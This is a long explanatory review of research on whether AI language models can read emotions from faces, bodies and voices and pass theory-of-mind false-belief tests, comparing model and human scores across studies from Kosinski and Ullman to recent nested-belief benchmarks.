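Reading the Mind in the Eyes is a harder test. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of only the eye region, each with a choice of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. According to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, people normally get 26 to 30 right, and a score below 22 suggests a significant impairment. The pictures came from magazines, and nobody knows what most of the people in them were feeling, so the answer key is based on what the test's makers and their judges saw in the eyes.

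Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, gave the test to GPT-4o and to 51 adults, and GPT-4o did better. Over 8,000 papers cite the test, so it could easily have been in GPT-4o's training data. They therefore repeated the experiment with a newer multiracial version, which first went online in April 2024, six months after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o also beat a sample of 400 people on that version. The timing is strong evidence against contamination, at least for the pictures and answers.

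The researchers then turned the pictures upside down. People find inverted faces harder to read, apparently because they rely on the arrangement of the features as well as the features themselves. On the original test, people's scores fell by about 15 percent, while GPT-4o's fell by more than half. On the multiracial version, GPT-4o scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which means it was repeating the same mistakes rather than guessing. People who misread threatening eyes tended to call them angry, whether the eyes were upright or inverted. GPT-4o did the same with upright eyes, but with inverted ones it systematically chose "scared", the answer people were least likely to give.

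Upside-down faces are rare in practice, and OpenAI had warned that GPT-4o had trouble with rotated images. But the result shows that a machine can match people on ordinary pictures while processing them differently, and can then fail where nobody would think to check. The model also did better with White faces than with others, which the human participants did not do overall.

Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, compared GPT-4o with much larger human samples, 17,680 people on the original test and 9,295 on the multiracial version. GPT-4o averaged 90 percent on the original and 83 percent on the multiracial version, while people averaged 71 and 62 percent. The human average on the original is just under 26 right answers out of 36, at the very bottom of the normal range, so these volunteers may have been a little careless. GPT-4o averaged about 32, above that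 range. Its advantage held among weak, middling and strong performers, although the best individuals got every item of the original right and GPT-4o never did.

Akben and colleagues then drew random groups of 5 to 90 people and took the word with the most votes as each group's answer. They did the same with repeated runs of GPT-4o. Human groups beat groups of GPT-4o runs, and mixed groups, with nine people for every run of the model, beat both.

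Strachan and colleagues' finding about repeated mistakes explains why voting helps people more than models. Suppose that 62 percent of people choose the right word for a face and the rest split evenly among the three wrong ones. Each wrong word gets about 13 percent, so the most common answer in a large group will almost certainly be right. If a model gives the same wrong word for a face on nearly every run, the most common answer across ninety runs will still be wrong. An organisation checking a model's reading therefore learns much less from running the model again than from asking another person.

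However, when a test's answer key comes from what a group of judges saw in the picture, a large crowd will tend to agree with it almost automatically. Such a test can't show whether the human groups were good at reading minds or at reproducing the majority view of what a pair of eyes looks like.

### Moving bodies and voices

The models' lead over people shrinks or disappears in tests that use movement and sound. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) tested three older Gemini models on short acted clips. For gestures, people got 77 percent right and the best model got 71 percent. Both did poorly with only tone of voice to go by. People got 45 percent right and the best model got 47 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful.

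The best model recognised 85 percent of positive gestures but only 59 percent of negative ones, while people did equally well on both. None of the models recognised any gesture that expressed hurt. An average of 71 percent would look acceptable, but a model used to monitor patients for distress needs to recognise the negative emotions that these models often miss.

A model could recognize much of the emotion in speech from the words alone, without using the tone. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a test designed to separate the effects of words and tone, with 7,939 multiple-choice questions based on existing recordings. In some, an actor says something bland, such as the time of day, in an angry or happy voice. In others, the words and the voice agree, or they clash, as in sarcastic lines from television. The last group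 contains only wordless sounds, such as laughter and sighs.

Five of the models Chen and colleagues tested could process audio. The table shows the range of scores they got from the recordings alone, and the score for always naming the most common emotion.

| Recording | Models, percent correct | Always naming the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.5–34.9 | 16.9 |
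| Words and voice agree | 30.7–42.4 | 26.5 |
| Words and voice clash | 35.8–38.5 | 39.0 |
| No words | 15.7–22.7 | 32.6 |

In the last two rows, no model did better than always guessing the most common emotion without listening to the recordings. The comparison is harsh because the models had no information about which emotion was most common, but it shows how little they got from the sound. When the words were neutral, they tended to answer "neutral" whatever the tone of voice. They seemed to detect something off in sarcastic recordings, but labelled most of them as ridicule or frustration.

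Adding a transcript to the recordings of neutral sentences helped only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 35 to 42 percent. One open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, fell from 34 to 20 percent. The transcript added no emotional information to the recording, so it can only have drawn the model's answer towards the neutral words.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely mostly on the words and not the voice. That fits the scores for neutral words, but it can't be the whole explanation. When the words and voice agreed, models given only the transcript got no more than 39 percent right. If they were good at reading emotion in words and missed only the tone, they should have done much better there. Some of the difficulty must come from short clips without context and from overlapping labels, such as "frustration" and "anger". Chen and colleagues compare the models with various kinds of guessing but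 not with human listeners, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the models rather than the test.

### Scoring a clash between words and voice

LISTEN sorts recordings into a few groups, but in real conversation words and voice can clash a lot, a little or not at all. Jing and Laban found a way to measure how much they clash. The colleague's flat "fine" can illustrate their method.

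A public dictionary gives thousands of English words a rating from −1 to 1 on three scales: valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control someone feels). A sentence's score is the average of its words' ratings. A separate program, trained on podcasts, rates the sound of the voice on the same scales. For example, the word "fine" might score 0.6 for valence, −0.3 for arousal and 0.2 for dominance, while the voice saying it might score −0.3, −0.5 and −0.1.

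Each set of ratings is a point in three-dimensional space, and the mismatch is the straight-line distance d between the two points. Here the differences are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, so d = √(0.81 + 0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.97.

A distance of 0.97 means little until one knows which distances are normal. Jing and Laban therefore fit two overlapping bell curves to the distances in a large set of recordings, one for sentences whose words and voice roughly match and one for sentences where they do not. The score is the probability that a sentence belongs to the second group:

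p = π₂N₂(d) / (π₁N₁(d) + π₂N₂(d))

N₁(d) and N₂(d) are the heights of the two curves at distance d, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of sentences in each group. If the second curve is far higher than the first at distance 0.97, the colleague's "fine" gets a score close to 1.

To check that the score is meaningful, two people listened to 180 scripted recordings and judged whether the words and voice clashed. They heard a clash in 15 to 17 percent of the low-scoring recordings and in 85 to 92 percent of the others. They agreed with each other only moderately, so hearing a clash depends partly on the listener.

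Jing and Laban then asked whether a higher score makes a model more likely to name the wrong emotion. They used scripted sentences that actors read with a given emotion, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and unscripted monologues from online videos. For OpenAI's GPT-audio, a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 for the scripted sentences, 1.15 for *Friends* and 1.20 for the monologues. These figures are adjusted for the emotion and the length of the recording.

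An odds ratio sounds larger than the change in error rate it represents. GPT-audio got about 11 percent of the scripted sentences wrong when it had both words and sound, and an odds ratio of 1.25 would raise that to 13 percent. For *Friends*, the error rate would rise from about 44 percent to 47 percent.

The kind of speech matters far more than the mismatch. GPT-audio was right about 89 percent of the time on the scripted sentences and 56 percent on *Friends*. The wording of the scripted sentences makes the emotion clear ("Oh no, tell me this is not true, please!"), and the model got 82 percent from the transcripts alone. In *Friends*, a line such as "Oh, that's so Monica" can be affectionate or sarcastic, depending on the tone. Yet GPT-audio did slightly worse on *Friends* when it could hear the actors than when it only read their lines. On the unscripted monologues it got 54 percent from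 the transcripts. A company that tested its product on acted sentences would greatly overestimate how well it handles ordinary talk.

Jing and Laban think models take in both the words and the voice but fail to reconcile them. They disagree with the view that models simply ignore the voice, because a clash between the two would then cause no more errors with the audio than without it. In their tests, clashes consistently increased errors only when the model had the audio. Their explanation is plausible for the scripted sentences but less convincing for the monologues, where the mismatch score predicted errors just as well when the model had only the text. Perhaps unusual wording makes those sentences difficult with or without the audio.

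The size of the effect is also uncertain. The effect on *Friends* disappeared when a different program was used to rate the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni showed no effect on the monologues. GPT-audio gave no usable answer for about 15 percent of the monologues, and the effect there is no longer significant if those cases count as errors.

The sound and the words do seem to contain the information needed for a right answer. Jing and Laban trained simple classifiers on only the six ratings of each scripted sentence, and these got between 85 and 96 percent right. The classifiers did better when words and voice clashed, because the gap was a clue. Training on labelled examples from the same collection gave them an advantage, but their results suggest that general-purpose models are weak at tone because of how developers have trained them, and that the weakness may not last.

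### Emotions that nobody acted

Frey and Osborne wrote about *natural* emotion, and results for acted material are only limited evidence about that. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, tested three open models on photographs from AffectNet, a collection of faces from the internet, and on speech from podcasts. The models chose from five emotions, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. They got 49 to 64 percent of the faces right and 27 to 37 percent of the speech.

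These were small models (roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters), and the strongest systems of late 2026 may do much better. The labels came from observers, so a low score on podcasts means that the models often disagreed with human listeners, who may themselves have misjudged the speaker.

Zhao and colleagues also identified the internal units that fired most selectively for each emotion and switched off the top half a percent. In Google's Gemma-4-12B, accuracy on faces with the matching emotion fell from 60 to 35 percent. Accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly, and switching off the same number of random units had almost no effect. Switching off units identified with voices also affected the recognition of faces, and vice versa. The models apparently have something like a partly shared representation of anger, whether they see it or hear it. If so, their poor results with speech are more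 likely due to extracting too little information from the sound than to lacking a representation of the emotion.

Fewer tests use people's own reports as the answer key. One that does is Suominen's master's thesis, *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (2026), in which 519 people watched videos or looked at images and rated how strongly these made them feel a range of emotions. GPT-4 was given the same material and predicted the ratings closely. Using self-reports avoids the problem of strangers guessing at someone's feelings, but the study tested a different skill from reading emotion in a person. GPT-4 predicted how people tend to react to a scene without seeing them, so it would be no help with a viewer whose reaction is unusual, such as someone who loves spiders.

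### What posing and multiple choice leave out

An actor who poses fear wants the audience to see it, but in ordinary life people often want to hide what they feel or don't care whether anyone notices. A model can learn the signals that people use to make an emotion obvious and still miss the annoyance in a polite "fine". It may also label a smile as happy when, like the judo fighters' smiles, it is mostly for the audience.

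Multiple choice also makes these tests easier because people can rule out wrong answers. Someone who would never have thought of "relief" can still find it by eliminating joy, hope, regret and sadness. Barrett and colleagues report that when people match posed faces to words from a list, they appear to recognise even invented emotions with made-up expressions. Models have also done well without a list to choose from, at least in writing. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 described in its own words how fictional characters would feel, and scored above the human average.

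All the recognition tests described here asked the model about a feeling, so they can't test whether a model notices an emotion when nobody has asked about one. For example, a chatbot has to notice distress in a passing remark while it is helping someone with a spreadsheet.

Tests also tend to contain similar numbers of happy, sad and frightened faces, while in most real settings strong emotions are rare. Suppose one caller in fifty to a helpline is in acute distress, and a program correctly labels 90 percent of those callers and 90 percent of the rest. Out of a thousand calls, it will flag 18 of the 20 distressed callers and 98 of the others. About one alert in six will be genuine, even though the program would score 90 percent on a test.

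Barrett and colleagues want researchers to follow the same people through many situations, recording voice, posture and surroundings as well as the face, and to let participants describe their own feelings as they watch the videos. These recordings would also let researchers compare machines with people who know the participants well, which is a more demanding baseline. Long-time colleagues are usually best at telling when someone's "fine" means trouble, but none of these tests has compared a machine with them.

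## Story tests of what people believe

Emotion tests need someone to judge which answer is right. False-belief stories mostly avoid that problem, because the right answer follows from who saw what. A researcher can also change one detail of a story and work out in advance how the answer should change. Much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models has been about what happens to their answers after such changes.

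### Kosinski's claim

The dispute began in February 2023, when Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested OpenAI's models on 40 false-belief tasks. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that the first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40 percent of them. A version from January 2022 solved 70 percent, about as many as six-year-olds do, and GPT-3.5, the newest, solved 90 percent. Kosinski suggested that the ability was a by-product of learning language. Text often describes people who believe different things, and keeping track of what a character knows makes it easier to predict what the character will say next.

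A model could have passed many of these tasks with a cruder rule, such as always answering that the character is mistaken. Kosinski therefore rewrote the stories and added controls for a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, published in a journal in 2024. Half of the tasks are transfer stories like Sally's, and half are "unexpected contents" stories, in which someone finds a mislabelled container. Each task has a false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief is true. If the false-belief story is about a mislabelled bag, for example, the character looks inside in one control, the label is correct in another, and a cousin explains what the bag contains in the third. All four stories are then repeated with the contents and the label swapped.

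To solve the task, the model must correctly answer two questions about each of the eight stories, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. Someone guessing at random between two answers to each question would get all 16 right about once in 65,000 attempts.

GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 percent when Kosinski rewrote the stories, and to 20 percent when it also had to pass the controls. Most of its early success evidently came from something simpler than following beliefs. GPT-4, released in 2023, fell only from 95 to 75 percent, solving 90 percent of the contents tasks and 60 percent of the transfer tasks.

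Kosinski compared GPT-4's 75 percent with the scores of six-year-olds in a meta-analysis of 178 studies. The comparison is rough and probably a little unfair to GPT-4, since psychologists don't usually ask a child 16 questions before giving credit for one task.

### The transparent bag

The best-known objection came within weeks of Kosinski's first results. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took some of Kosinski's stories and made small edits that should change the answer.

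In one of the original stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The test then gives the model the start of a sentence, "She believes that the bag is full of", and records the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. That is the right answer, because the label is Sam's only evidence.

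Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam can see the popcorn when she reads the label, and people normally trust their eyes over a label, so she should believe the bag is full of popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 percent and "popcorn" 0 percent.

The same model did better when the sentence was about Sam's tastes. After reading that Sam is delighted to have found the bag, it completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" 58 percent of the time and "chocolate" 36 percent. A love of popcorn doesn't explain Sam's delight if she thinks she has found chocolate.

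Ullman at first reported this second answer as another failure, but later corrected it. The original prompt had an extra space between two sentences, and with that space GPT-3.5 favoured "chocolate". The space changed the model's answer even though it had no bearing on what Sam likes to eat.

GPT-3.5 also failed when Sam could not read, when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 answered "basket" with 99 percent probability, although Mark had moved it himself. It had apparently learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

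Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261 is more likely to have memorised the small ones than to have learned 99 percent of multiplication.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few chosen failures do not show how often a model fails. A failure may also have nothing to do with understanding minds. GPT-3.5 might not understand transparency, just as children from poor families once got an intelligence-test question wrong because they did not know what a regatta was.

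Kosinski's own controls lowered GPT-3.5's score to 20 percent, which supports Ullman's view of that model. But the regatta argument is fair, and other researchers could test it.

### What the models had missed

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) added one hint at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers to find out which missing step caused the model's failures. In one story, Anna reads the "jam" label on a container of ice cream and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves ice cream or jam. The model answered each version of each story 20 times.

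| What the story says about the container or the character | GPT-3.5, percent correct | GPT-4, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| She recognises what the label says instead | not tested | 27 |
| She visualises what is inside instead | not tested | 56 |

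Guessing would have been right half the time, so GPT-4's score of 20 percent means that it was consistently choosing the label. Explaining that people can see through the container made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion about transparency. GPT-4 did much better when the story mentioned that Anna recognised the contents. The last two rows rule out some simpler explanations, such as the idea that any extra sentence would have helped by separating the label from the question.

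Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. They treat this as a gap in common sense, and Keller and Eisenmann likewise suggest that a model trained only on language has trouble with this inference because it has never seen a transparent bag. However, working out what someone knows from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind, and a story in which Anna recognises the ice cream leaves the model little of that to work out. The experiment shows clearly where GPT-4 failed, but it does not rule out a failure in theory of mind.

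Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, called for patiently ruling out other explanations, as researchers on animal behaviour do, including by testing whether learned associations could explain the right answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) discusses a separate dispute over whether right answers would show that a model represents other minds at all.

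### How people do on the same stories

Ullman assumed that the changes would not trouble anyone with a theory of mind, but had not tried them on people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison that did, in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave the altered false-belief stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did badly, but a model that fails on a transparent box is making a mistake that some people make too. The people may have been hurrying, or may have recognised a familiar plot and stopped reading closely.

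In the main part of the study, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to 250 people and, in 2023, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. Nearly all the people and the models got the ordinary false-belief stories right. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining "strange stories" about things like lies and misunderstandings. It did about as well on newly written items as on published ones, so it was probably not reciting answers.

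GPT-4 fell behind people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, because a friend would be unlikely to insult curtains she knew were new. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but its usual answer about Lisa was that the story did not make clear what she knew.

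That is literally true, so Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, and GPT-4 got every item right. They think OpenAI's training against making things up had kept the model from committing to an answer. GPT-4 had made the inference but not stated it, which is a different weakness from failing to understand Lisa.

LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It was the weakest model on most of the tests, but it beat people on faux pas with a perfect score, largely by assuming that the speaker did not know. Because that is always the right answer in the faux pas test, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker seemed not to know, might or might not have known, or seemed to know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly, but LLaMA2-70B answered much the same whether the speaker seemed to know or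 the story gave no clue.

### Stories written to make models fail

By late 2024, models were doing so well on the standard stories that researchers had started searching for harder ones automatically. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that builds stories from simple actions. Characters enter and leave rooms, move or alter objects, and tell each other things privately or in front of everyone. A character may also watch secretly, or miss what happens while distracted by a phone. After each action, the program updates its record of the facts and of every character's beliefs, so it can work out the right answers without asking a language model.

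The program then searches for stories that one particular model finds difficult. It extends a story by a few actions, asks the model questions about it, and gives the result a score:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions about story s that the model answers correctly, and h(s) is a penalty that is larger when the story is less likely to end up as the researchers want, for example with a certain number of characters. The search continues from the stories with the lowest f, where the model answers many questions wrong and the story is still likely to meet the researchers' requirements.

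On the worst set of stories for each model, GPT-4o answered 9 percent of first-order questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. The search keeps the stories on which a model fails, so these scores reflect its weak spots rather than its usual performance. GPT-4o's score varied widely with the kind of action in the stories, reaching 77 percent on one set with private conversations.

Sclar and colleagues found that the models had trouble keeping track of basic facts, such as where an object was at a given point in the story. A model that loses track of the apple can't work out where Anne thinks it is, however well it understands Anne. Even so, the result was a useful corrective to the near-perfect scores of the time. The original ExploreToM tests models only through questions, but researchers have since made versions that test planning.

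### Reasoning models and the altered stories

All the models described so far answered without writing out their reasoning first. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether reasoning models handle Ullman's changes better. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude, and ran Claude with and without reasoning. Because Ullman's stories had been online for years, the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles.

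One version of the story replaces the transparent bag with a see-through cardboard shoe box. The box contains children's toys, but its label says "nike shoes". Jake, a shoe enthusiast, finds the box and reads the label. Claude, GPT-5 and R1 all answered correctly that Jake would see the toys. Grok-3-mini got full marks on one of the two questions and half marks on the other, and Claude without its reasoning got half marks on both.

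On the 14 questions with published scores, the reasoning models earned between 9 and 10 points, and Claude without reasoning earned 7. In one story, Jake puts toys in the box himself, writes a false label, and then reads it. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake would believe the label over his memory of what he had just done. When de Haan and colleagues asked why, it changed its answer and correctly explained that Jake had written the label and knew it was false.

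De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could already solve the problem, but not reliably. They think training a model to reason makes it more robust but does not give it a new kind of social reasoning. They also rely on earlier research on mathematics and programming, which found that such training mostly helps models reach answers they could already produce on some attempts.

The explanation fits what the researchers saw, but they have little evidence for it. They tried only a handful of stories and acknowledge that they cannot measure the size of the effect. Asking "why?" may also have signaled to Claude that its answer was wrong.

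The reasoning models still failed on two of the changes. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back and enters the room, the flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that he will look for it on the suitcase. Every model answered that he would look on the chest. Claude's reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task". In the other story, Lin moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got even half marks.

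De Haan and colleagues suggest that one has to picture the room to see the difference. The wording may also be partly to blame. Ullman's version of the flower story is about a cat, and in it John looks around the room when he gets back. The new version leaves that out but keeps the line saying that the character doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a careful reader might well think that Adu would go to the chest first. It is hard to know how bad these mistakes are, because no people took the new test and people had failed on half of Ullman's alterations.

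Older benchmark scores also suggest that reasoning doesn't always make models more robust. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got all the false-belief questions right, compared with 38.5 percent for GPT-4o. But when the character's belief was true, o1-preview got only 36 percent right, compared with 80.5 percent for GPT-4o. The reasoning model seems to have attributed false beliefs to characters who had none, roughly the same mistake GPT-3.5 made about Mark and the cat.

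### Adult scores on nested beliefs

Ordinary social life can involve several nested beliefs, as when someone worries that a friend thinks they know about a surprise. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle such beliefs. The study came out in a journal in January 2026, but it describes an earlier generation of models, queried between February 2023 and January 2024.

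One test used seven stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as rivalry at work and marital infidelity. Each story came with ten statements about what the characters thought or felt and ten about plain facts, all to be marked true or false. On the statements about mental states, GPT-4 was right about 89 percent of the time and people about 90 percent. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 84 percent. Google's LaMDA scored exactly 50 percent because it marked every statement true.

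The human score comes from over 29,000 people, each of whom judged a single statement. Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct if more than half of the people who saw it were right. If 60 percent of people had been right about every statement, the human score would have been 100 percent. A typical adult would therefore probably score below 90, and the score GPT-4 matched was closer to that of a group deciding by majority vote.

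GPT-4 scored 93 percent on the hardest statements and people scored 82 percent, but there were only 14 such statements and the difference was not statistically significant. People did better at the fifth level (98 percent) than at the fourth (82 percent), which is odd if each extra level makes a question harder. Street and colleagues wonder whether people use a different mental process at that depth. A simpler possibility is that the higher-level questions did not require deeper reasoning.

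### Counting the events behind a belief

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many questions with four nested beliefs can be answered without keeping four beliefs apart. It proposes a way to measure how many beliefs must be kept apart in a given story.

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan are in a kitchen. Dan puts the spare key in a drawer while the others watch, and each of them can see the others watching. Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the key is? The question is fourth order because it has four nested beliefs, but the answer is obviously the drawer, because everyone saw this one event and knows that everyone else saw it.

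Now let the story go on:

1. Dan puts the key in the drawer while all four watch.
2. Dan leaves. Cara moves the key to a jar while Ann and Ben watch.
3. Cara leaves. Ben moves the key to a shelf while Ann watches.
4. Ben leaves. Ann puts the key in her pocket.

One can answer the same question by building it up one person at a time and finding the latest event that settles each shorter question.

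| Question | Latest event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Ann think the key is? | 4 | Pocket |
| Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is? | 3 | Shelf |
| Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks it is? | 2 | Jar |
| Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks it is? | 1 | Drawer |

Ann knows that Ben left before she took the key, so she expects him to think it is on the shelf. She also knows that Ben saw Cara leave after the key went into the jar, and that Ben and Cara both saw Dan leave while the key was still in the drawer.

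You and colleagues call the number of different events in the middle column the *effective order* of the question. If a question names k people, and s₁ to s_k are the events that settle the k successive questions, then

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

where the bars mean the number of distinct members. When everyone watches Dan put the key away and nothing else happens, all four entries are event 1, so r = 1. In the longer story they are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so r = 4. A question has full effective order when r equals k.

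Even a question with full effective order can allow a shortcut. Dan thinks the key is in the drawer, so anyone who ignored the other three people and considered only what Dan thinks would also get the right answer. That shortcut fails if Dan secretly watches through the window as Ann pockets the key, because he then knows where it is. Ann doesn't know that he knows, so the right answer is still the drawer.

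### How deep the earlier tests went

You et al. applied the measure to several existing tests. Hi-ToM's questions go up to fourth order. Of the 120 at that order, only three have an effective order of four, and 89 have an effective order of one or two. In 85 percent of cases, the right answer also matches either the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location. ExploreToM does little better. Only 6.6 percent of its second-order questions about location actually separate two beliefs, so the difficulty of its stories came mostly from something other than nesting.

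For the stories by Street and colleagues, You and colleagues used a language model to identify the event behind each belief. Street and colleagues count the person answering as one of the minds, so their levels are higher than the orders of belief used elsewhere.

| Level in Street and colleagues' test | Nested mental states | Average effective order | GPT-4, percent correct | People, percent correct |
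|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 73 | 82 |
| 5 | 3–4 | 1.50 | 82 | 98 |
| 6 | 3–4 | 2.00 | 93 | 82 |

Statements at the "sixth order" thus involve only about two separate events on average. Some of the stories also spell out the nested belief in a single sentence, so the reader only has to find it. This would help explain why the scores go up and down instead of falling steadily. GPT-4 matched adults on complicated sentences about minds, but the test could not show that either GPT-4 or the adults can follow four or five diverging beliefs.

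### Questions that need every step

To find out, You and colleagues wrote a new test, HopToM, planning who knows what before writing each story. Each of its 200 stories has five main questions, from first to fifth order, all with full effective order. Each story also has four control questions, which someone could often answer with fewer steps. The models had to write their answers without a list of options. You and colleagues tested four recent models in September 2026, at first without extended thinking, the setting in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

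| Percent correct | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

The average falls most between first and second order, by nearly 30 points. The small rise at fifth order probably doesn't reflect deeper understanding. In these stories, as in the one about the key, the deepest belief goes back to one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right by luck.

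People did badly too. Twenty Chinese adults read three of the stories and got 6.7 percent of the fourth-order questions and 11.7 percent of the fifth-order ones right. But they could not reread a story while answering its nine questions, while the models had the text throughout. The participants also got more than 40 percent of the first-order questions wrong, which suggests that they had forgotten much of what happened. The result therefore can't show that models follow nested beliefs better than people do, but it casts doubt on the idea that adults follow them easily, at least with strangers in a story they have read once.

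When the models were wrong, they were often answering an easier question. You et al. studied this in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, whose internal workings they could inspect. On fourth-order questions, 75 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, as if someone asked about Dan had stopped at Cara. The researchers then blocked the models from using one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the full question typically made its answer over a hundred thousand times less likely. When it had answered a shorter question, hiding that paragraph made almost no difference, because the model had been relying on the wrong event.

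### What helps

Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average score on the 500 main questions in prose stories from about 40 to 55 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35 to 60 percent and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 60, but GPT-6 Sol, which had started highest, gained less than three points.

Extended thinking helped far more. With it switched on, the four models averaged 60.5 percent at fourth order and 57.9 percent at fifth, about three times their earlier scores. This agrees with de Haan and colleagues' finding that reasoning matters most on questions where a quick answer is tempting but wrong. The fall to 20 percent came when the models answered immediately, so it doesn't show the limit of what these systems can do. Even with extended thinking, though, they got about two in five of the hardest questions wrong.

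HopTrace, a method from You and colleagues, got the best results by splitting the task between a model and an ordinary program. The model only turns the story into a list of events, noting who saw each one and who knew that they saw it. The program then looks up the latest event for each step, as in the table about the key. Without extended thinking, this raised the average score on the prose stories to 77 percent, and to 70 percent at fourth order. With extended thinking, it reached 83 percent at fourth order and 86 percent at fifth. When the researchers wrote the list of events themselves, the program answered all 90 sample questions correctly, so HopTrace's remaining mistakes on those questions came from the models' records of who had seen what.

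For one model, the form of the question mattered as much as any of this. When You et al. offered seven possible answers instead of having the models write their own, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the main questions rose from 35 to 89 percent, while the scores of GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. The wrong options were places or states mentioned in the same story, so Claude could not easily have eliminated them without following the plot. It must have been able to work out many answers that it did not produce when it had to write them unaided.

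The study by You and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, which are stronger than the models in its table. The published scores vary so much between settings that they are a poor guide to how those systems would do.

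## Whether right answers show a model of other minds

A language model that answers that Sally will look in the basket may have worked out what she believes and wants, and predicted her behaviour from that. It may instead have used a shortcut, such as choosing the place where the object started, which is usually the right answer in such stories. Altered stories expose some shortcuts, but a model that passes them could still be using others. Researchers have therefore tried two more direct approaches, checking whether a model's answers fit together as if they came from a single theory of how minds work, and looking inside the model while it answers.

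### Why the evaluations disagree

Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers disagree about whether models have a theory of mind partly because they mean different things by "having" one. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. In Ullman's example, a lookup table could match a person's answers to multiplication problems without multiplying anything. In the mirror test, an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot that passes this test by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, without recognising its reflection.

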